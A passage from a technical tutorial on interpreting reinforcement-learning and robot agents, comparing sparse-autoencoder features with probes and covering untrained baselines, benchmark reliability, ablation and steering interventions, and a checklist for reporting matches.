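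To keep the comparison fair, they simulated a practitioner choosing among several methods. They trained five standard methods on the model's ordinary activations, picked the best one for each task on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the choices. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

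Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no gain on average when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. They had expected one in each case, because using a short list of meaningful features should reduce overfitting. SAE probes also often did worse when the type of input changed. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. An agent's "door" feature could likewise respond only to doors on the recorded floors, which is another reason to test units on altered starts.

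One result did favour a single feature. While examining a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the researchers noticed a feature that often disagreed with the labels and was often right. On the sentences that a panel of three language models judged to be mislabelled, this feature did better than probes trained on the faulty labels. The feature was learned without labels, so it can't have learned their errors. An ordinary probe also pointed to many of the mislabelled sentences once the researchers knew to look. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a later post by Kantamneni and Engels, says that such problems were much easier to spot with SAE features, and that an ordinary probe might have missed a misleading feature that was only the second or third most relevant.

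Peng and colleagues point out that these negative results all concern detecting known concepts, not discovering unknown ones. They aren't surprised that SAEs do worse than probes at detection, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activations it approximates. But a probe can't be used to find concepts that nobody has thought of. SAEs have been more successful at open questions, such as which concepts in a headline predict how many people will click on it.

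This argument also applies well to agents. A probe is the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether a layer contains "no key". But one of DuPlessie's SAE features seems to respond when Ms. Pac-Man is leaving a corner she has largely cleared, and few people would have thought to label those states.

### Chess concepts that nobody had labelled

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for unlabelled concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They wanted to find ideas that chess players did not yet have, and to see whether strong players could learn them.

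Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) with those along a worse one (z⁻). They then looked for a vector v, with one weight per neuron, that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step t

The vector may represent whatever the better plan has more of. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values keeps most weights at zero, so the vector involves few neurons, whereas an SAE feature may involve many. The method uses no human labels, but it isn't fully unsupervised, because AlphaZero's preference for one continuation over the other serves as a label.

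Most candidates were useless, so the researchers used several filters to remove them. They started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find concepts that AlphaZero learned late. For each candidate, they collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

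The last filter, for novelty, kept a vector only if directions taken from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better than directions taken from human games did. This filter removed another 27.1%.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted unaided a set of puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

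| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. These results are encouraging but don't establish that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, they may have learned to expect counterintuitive moves in general. A comparison with random positions would have helped to rule this out, but the study included one only for the networks.

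Nobody had labels for these vectors, so no probe could have found them and their balanced accuracy can't be calculated. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as a mixture of tactical threats and better piece placement, but say this description may be incomplete. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar unit in a simpler agent has an easier task, because they can name a property it might represent, write a rule to label that property and score the unit on new episodes.

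### Reading the two scores together

The probe's score and the unit's score should come from the same held-out episodes. A probe's score counts as high only if it clearly exceeds the scores of the observation-only probe and a probe on the untrained network. A unit's score counts as high only if it exceeds both the best score from a search with shuffled labels and the score of the best unit in an untrained network.

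| Best unit | Probe | Most likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The layer contains the property, and one unit tracks it | Intervene on the unit |
| Low | High | The information is spread over several units, or follows from other things the layer represents | Test small groups of units and SAEs of other sizes |
| High | Low | The probe's training failed, or the unit is not a simple weighted sum with a cut-off | Check the probe's data, penalty and cut-off |
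| Low | Low | No weighted sum of this layer separates the states well | Check other layers and plot the activations |

Box directions in Sokoban have high unit and probe scores, while most squares in OthelloGPT have low unit scores and high probe scores. When only the probe score is high, it would be wrong to report either that the agent lacks the property or that it has a concept of it. The probe score isn't enough to show a concept because a probe can read a combination such as "early and near, or late and far" from a localist code.

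A high unit score with a low probe score is suspicious, because a neuron with a cut-off is itself a linear classifier that the probe could have learned. The usual cause is probably too few positive states, since a probe has to learn hundreds of weights while a unit needs only a cut-off. If the gap remains with more data, the unit may be a top-k feature or a group, which a linear probe may not be able to match.

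Low scores for both the unit and the linear probe don't show that the property is absent. If all the channels in a layer rise and fall together, as they nearly did in Heist, a weighted sum of them can't isolate a middle value any better than a single channel with one cut-off. A small neural network trained as a probe could isolate it, but might also compute the property from simpler information in the layer. The observation-only and untrained controls are therefore even more important for such a probe than for a linear one.

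## Checking that a match reflects what the agent uses

A unit can match a property on new episodes, score higher than any match found with shuffled labels, and still have no effect on what the agent does. These scores come only from observing the agent. To find out what a unit contributes, a researcher has to change it and see what happens, preferably after two checks that take less work and can expose a weak match.

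### How an unused unit can score well

A unit can score well because it copies the agent's input, follows an overlapping property, or tracks the right property without affecting the agent's actions. The table gives examples for the constructed maze.

| | Early | No key (baseline level) | Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | Passes on a step counter | Passes on the absence of a key icon on the screen | Responds to a door that fills the view |
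| Follows an overlapping property | Responds to having no key | Responds to the first room, where the agent rarely has a key | Responds to holding a key |
| Does not affect actions | Feeds only the value estimate, which the trained agent does not consult when it acts | Has outgoing weights near zero, because the next layer gets "no key" from another neuron | Raises the score of every action equally |

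The last example has no effect because the agent's action probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores.

An agent can use a unit that only copies an input. If the agent uses a step counter to decide when to give up on a distant door, it relies on the unit that passes the counter on, even though training did not have to create that unit. Comparing the agent with an untrained network therefore helps show where a match comes from, but only an intervention shows whether the agent uses the matched unit.

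### Repeating the procedure on an untrained copy

The untrained copy has the same architecture as the agent but random weights. It should process inputs saved from the trained agent's episodes, because it would visit different states if it played by itself. The researcher then repeats the procedure on its activations, including training the SAE, choosing the unit and cut-off, and computing the final score. If the best unit for "no key" scores 0.94 in the trained agent and 0.92 in the untrained copy, nearly all of the match was available without training. The probing studies showed that untrained recurrent networks can even retain a cue from earlier in the episode.

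The best-known warning comes from research on language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. For each SAE, a language model explained 100 features, using texts that activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether the words marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature.

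In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. The scores were close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word entered the network as fresh random noise. Reconstruction quality was also similar in many settings. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, where the randomised copies had lower explanation scores.

Features in randomised networks, however, tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words), while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A single-word feature is easy to explain, and a random network can preserve it because each word enters as its own vector. The equivalent in a game would be a unit that responds to one picture of a key, which could score well for "key in view" without any learning.

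Heap and colleagues also found that randomly redrawing each weight matrix with the mean and variance of the trained one gave results closer to the trained network's than the original starting weights did. The redrawn weights are therefore the stricter baseline.

The difference between trained and random networks may be clearer in agents than in language models. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess transcripts in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Ahmed and colleagues fitted an SAE to an untrained copy of OpenVLA, a robot-control model. Of the SAE's features, 84% were unused, and none of the rest could be given a name that held on new episodes. The trained model had 15–31 features with such names for decisions and 13–28 for states. Ahmed and colleagues name a feature only if it matches a listed concept with 90% precision. This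 rule is probably harder for a random network to pass than an explanation score, which accepts any description that fits.

The result can also depend on the layer. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues probed an untrained copy of another model, π0.5, for concepts from a cooking task. In the part that produces movements, the median AUC was 0.51, compared with at least 0.997 after training. In the part that processes images and text, the median was already 0.87 before training, because that part still receives the camera image and the positions of the robot's joints.

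### New seeds and new levels

The second check tests the match with a new random seed and on new levels. With a new seed, the researcher repeats the search for a matching unit, because feature 300 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 300 in another. On new levels, the researcher keeps the same unit and cut-off.

Two SAEs that Ahmed and colleagues trained on OpenVLA from different seeds shared 81–83% of their named features, and 73% of the shared ones had the same name. That overlap is well above the 30–42% that Paulo and Belrose found among all features of their SAEs. The naming rule probably raises it by discarding rarely active features, which tend to be unstable. The number of concepts found can still vary between seeds. On a bell-pressing task, one SAE had features for 16 of 74 concepts and the other for 23.

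Retraining the SAE with new seeds tests only the SAE. A study of one agent can support claims only about that agent, so a claim about all agents trained in a certain way also requires several agents, each trained from its own seed.

New levels are most useful when they separate properties that used to occur together. In the constructed maze, starting the agent with a key in hand would separate "early" from "no key".

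### Benchmarks for SAE quality

Choosing an SAE by its score on a standard benchmark may not be safer, because the benchmarks have problems of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for language-model SAEs. Two of SAEBench's tests involve ablation, which means switching features off. The first, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier on data where two attributes always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then switches off the features most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. The second, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether this harms that classifier more than classifiers for related classes.

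To test whether the scores track quality, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and constructed a perfect SAE from the true features. On spurious correlation removal at its default setting of ten ablated features, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features ablated, the correlation between this score and true quality was −0.64. For targeted probe perturbation at its default setting, the correlation was about zero. On a real language model with 500 features ablated, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse.

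Both tests measure what ablation does to a classifier, not to the language model's own output. An agent study should instead measure how ablation changes what the agent does.

Sparse probing, which classifies inputs from a handful of SAE features, did better. Its scores had a correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with true quality for properties that the SAEs could at least partly represent. But it was also poor at separating similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants from seed noise, and four of those measured reconstruction.

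He also gives a rule for judging small differences, based on the standard deviation of the scores from five runs of the same evaluation. Two single runs need to differ by about 3.9 standard deviations to count as different at the 95% level. For spurious correlation removal at its default setting, the average score was 0.174 and the standard deviation was 0.008, so two runs that differ by less than about 0.03 don't count as different.

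### Switching units off and raising them

An intervention starts with a written prediction of which action or estimate will change, in which states and in which direction. Without that prediction, almost any change in behaviour could be taken as confirmation.

The usual way to ablate a neuron is to set it to zero. This works if the neuron's activation is normally zero. But if its activation is usually around 5, zero is an unusual value, and it is better to set the neuron to its average over states without the property.

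An SAE feature isn't part of the agent's network, so the researcher has to remove its contribution from the neurons. Jin and colleagues use

x′ = x + (α − 1)zd,

where x is the layer's activations, z the feature's activation and d its direction. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves everything as it was, and 2 doubles the feature. In the earlier worked example, feature A had an activation of 2.06 and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing it changes the layer from (1.8, 1.8, 1.4) to (0.56, 0.15, 1.40).

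This formula preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Replacing the whole layer with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the SAE's errors, and those errors can be serious. When Jin and colleagues replaced layer 16 of OpenVLA with an unedited reconstruction that captured 99.9% of the variance, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each component of a movement from 256 discrete values, so small errors can change the choice and build up until the robot stalls. With the same kind of replacement, π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer they tested.

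Scaling a feature does nothing in states where it is inactive. To activate it there, the researcher has to set it to a fixed value, and Ahmed and colleagues used 1.5 times its largest recorded activation. Ablation tests whether the agent needs the feature where it is normally active, while raising it tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour elsewhere. Raising a feature above its normal range may affect the agent's behaviour in ways the feature never does in ordinary play.

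Each unit also needs random control units that are active about as often and whose removal changes the layer about as much. If removing the controls changes the layer less, the comparison may show only that larger edits do more damage.

Researchers can measure the effects on action probabilities and value estimates on recorded states, where the agent faces the same situations with and without the edit. Measuring the effect on return requires new play, ideally from the same starting positions. The table shows a constructed example for the best SAE features in the maze. Each feature has 20 matched controls, and the last row gives the range over all of them.

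| Ablated | Probability of opening a door, with a key in hand | Probability of moving towards a key, without one | Value estimate in the first ten steps | Return per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| "Rewarding" feature | 0.35 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| "No key" feature | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| "Early" feature | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Random controls | 0.84–0.92 | 0.75–0.82 | 1.7–1.9 | 2.2–2.6 |

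The agent uses the "rewarding" feature to decide whether to open doors. The probability of opening falls by 61%, but return falls by only 24%, because an agent that fails to open a door can try again on its next move. Measuring only return would underestimate the effect.

Removing the "early" feature lowers the value estimate and leaves the actions unchanged. The agent therefore uses this feature only in its value estimate.

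The "no key" feature has no more effect than the controls, despite its balanced accuracy of 0.94. This doesn't prove that the agent ignores whether it has a key. Neurons 2 and 3 in the same layer also tracked "no key", so the next step is to ablate them together with the feature.

If a unit were no different from its 20 controls, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of showing the largest effect in the predicted direction. With three features and four measures there are 12 comparisons, so one such result would not be surprising. This is another reason to name the measure in advance.

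### Why the best match may have little effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows mathematically why observation can't replace intervention. Suppose two neurons have identical activations in every recorded state. The score for "open the door" could equal neuron 1, neuron 2, or five times neuron 1 minus four times neuron 2, and all three rules would fit the recordings equally well. But raising only neuron 1 by 1 would change the score by 1 under the first rule, 0 under the second and 5 under the third.

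Their first result generalises this example. If an edit moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which the recorded states never vary, the recording is compatible with the edit having an effect of any size and either sign. More sophisticated statistics on the same recording cannot narrow this range unless we can rule out some of the possible rules beforehand. Balanced accuracy has the same limitation because it depends only on recorded activations and labels.

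A researcher with access to the network can calculate its gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each neuron. Multiplying the edit by the gradient and averaging over states predicts the effect of a small edit. The theorem compares this prediction with one from a regression on recorded data, and splits the difference exactly into three parts:

- The regression's slope across states can differ from the network's sensitivity within each state.
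- Other neurons may normally change along with the unit, while the edit leaves them alone.
- The size of the edit may vary together with the network's sensitivity. This can happen in ablation, which changes more where the unit is more active, but not when the edit is the same in every state.

If the door score depends only on neuron 2, a regression on neuron 1 predicts an effect of 1, but the true effect is 0. The second part accounts for the whole difference.

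Guo and colleagues tested four language models and found that ranking features by discovery score and ranking them by steering effect gave largely different results. The discovery score ranked the feature with the strongest steering effect first in only 4 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3.3 on average for random choice. The typical rank correlation between the score and the effect was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model.

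The gradient identified the strongest feature in all 28 cases when the steering was weak, in 16 when the steering was as strong as the feature's largest activation, and in 5 at five times that strength. This comparison favours the gradient because the gradients and the steering effects came from the same prompts. On held-out prompts, ablating features chosen by gradient still had a larger effect than ablating those chosen by correlation in every case, but the gradient's advantage over the discovery score was uncertain.

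Computing the gradient of an action's log-probability takes one backward pass through the agent's network per state, so it uses far less compute than running new episodes. The gradient is good for shortlisting units to ablate, but large edits still have to be tested by running the agent in its environment.

### Interventions on acting systems

In an early study, *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) used the same approach on agents trained by reinforcement learning. They took the idea from experiments in which electrically stimulating a primate's motor cortex produces movements. They recorded the activity of every neuron in simulated driving and walking agents, along with quantities such as speed and turning rate. For each quantity, they picked the neuron whose activity had the most similar pattern of frequencies over time, then fixed that neuron's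 output to make the agent speed up or turn.

The driving agents had trained in light traffic and were tested on busier roads with obstacles. When people could trigger the selected neurons, one agent's success rate rose from 75% to 95%, with people intervening on only about three steps per episode. But the people also chose when to intervene, and no group triggered randomly chosen neurons, so the gain can't all be attributed to the matching method. A two-legged robot that had only learned to walk forward did a backflip when Li and colleagues activated the neurons for height, pitch and knee force together. Activating neurons can therefore produce behaviour that the agent never shows by itself.

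The 2026 robot studies use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA and π0.5 learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by reinforcement. Neither model has a value estimate or learned a reward function, so these studies can show how well the methods work but provide no evidence about units that represent rewarding states.

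Jin and colleagues ablated single SAE features in simulated household tasks. They tested features whose activity changes when the arm changes course, and compared them with the most active features and with random ones. The table gives the average success rates.

| Location of the feature | No ablation | Changes at events | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
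| π0.5, image and text part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, movement part, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The OpenVLA result is good evidence that the event scores identify features the policy uses. High activity doesn't explain the result, because the features selected by event score and the most active features had only 5% in common, and ablating the most active ones reduced success much less. However, ablating features selected for one task reduced success about as much on other tasks, so these features probably support movements that many tasks share.

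In the movement part of π0.5, removing almost any highly active feature made the robot fail. Jin and colleagues interpret this as general sensitivity to feature removal, not as evidence that the features represent particular events.

Changing a unit can also alter what the agent does without affecting its success rate. When Jin and colleagues multiplied a randomly chosen control feature in π0.5 by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still succeeded in all 30 attempts. A single control unit is therefore not enough, and the controls need the same detailed measurements as the unit under test.

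Ahmed and colleagues raised features in OpenVLA instead of removing them, testing 14 motion concepts such as "move up". For 12 of these, raising one feature increased the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random features and random directions never increased that share by more than 8 percentage points. The features did nearly as well as directions fitted with labels.

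In π0.5, the same intervention had the opposite effect. Raising a feature that matched movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while with random features it was 48%. Raising another feature, which matched the opposite direction but too imprecisely to be named, increased the share to 100%. Probes trained with labels had the same reversed sign, so the SAE did not cause the reversal. A unit that restrains a movement already under way would behave like this, although Ahmed and colleagues don't establish that this is the cause. The first feature's match had over 90% precision, but it identified only the axis of movement correctly, not the direction in which the feature pushes the arm.

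Both autumn 2026 studies of robot failures found features that help predict them. Ahmed and colleagues built an alarm from named features that caught 99% of π0.5's failures in simulation with 3% false alarms, compared with 95% and 6% for an alarm that used all activations. Explaining the failures was harder. A language model given the record of active features correctly identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

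Rogers and colleagues studied a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on ten household tasks. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 (97%) failed, compared with 48% of all attempts. The feature was active when the robot stood almost still near its target. This activity might cause the robot to stall or only result from the stall.

The feature might also respond partly to the objects in view. The agent succeeded at putting two moka pots on a stove only 12% of the time, so a feature that responds to moka pots would also be active mostly in failures. This is hard to rule out because the SAE was trained on the image part of the network's first layer, close to the camera input. However, the 29 failures came from four different tasks, so a single object is a less likely explanation.

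Rogers and colleagues did not ablate feature 480, but their setup would make this easy. They restored saved simulator states and let the robot continue from each one several times to estimate when a failure became unavoidable. Restoring a state just before feature 480 becomes active, then continuing with and without the feature, would show whether it contributes to the stall. Neither study tested whether changing the features behind an alarm prevents the failure.

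### A checklist for a published match

| Look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| The labelling rule, the prevalence and the four counts | Readers can't recalculate the score or judge the false alarms |
| A final score on whole episodes that played no part in choosing the unit | The match may be the luckiest of thousands |
| The unit's scores for overlapping properties | The name may belong to another property |
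| The same search on an untrained copy that received the same inputs | The match may come from the input |
| Several SAE seeds, and several agents for a general claim | The claim covers one SAE or one agent |
| New levels that separate properties which used to occur together | The match may hold only on the recorded levels |
| How the agent was trained | Readers can't tell whether reward could have shaped the unit |
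| A prediction made before the intervention | Any change in behaviour can count as support |
| Several random controls, matched for activity and size of edit | The effect may reflect only the size of the edit |
| Action probabilities and the predicted behaviour, as well as return | General damage and a specific effect look alike |
| Ablation, if the claim is that the agent needs the unit | Raising the unit shows only that it can push the agent |
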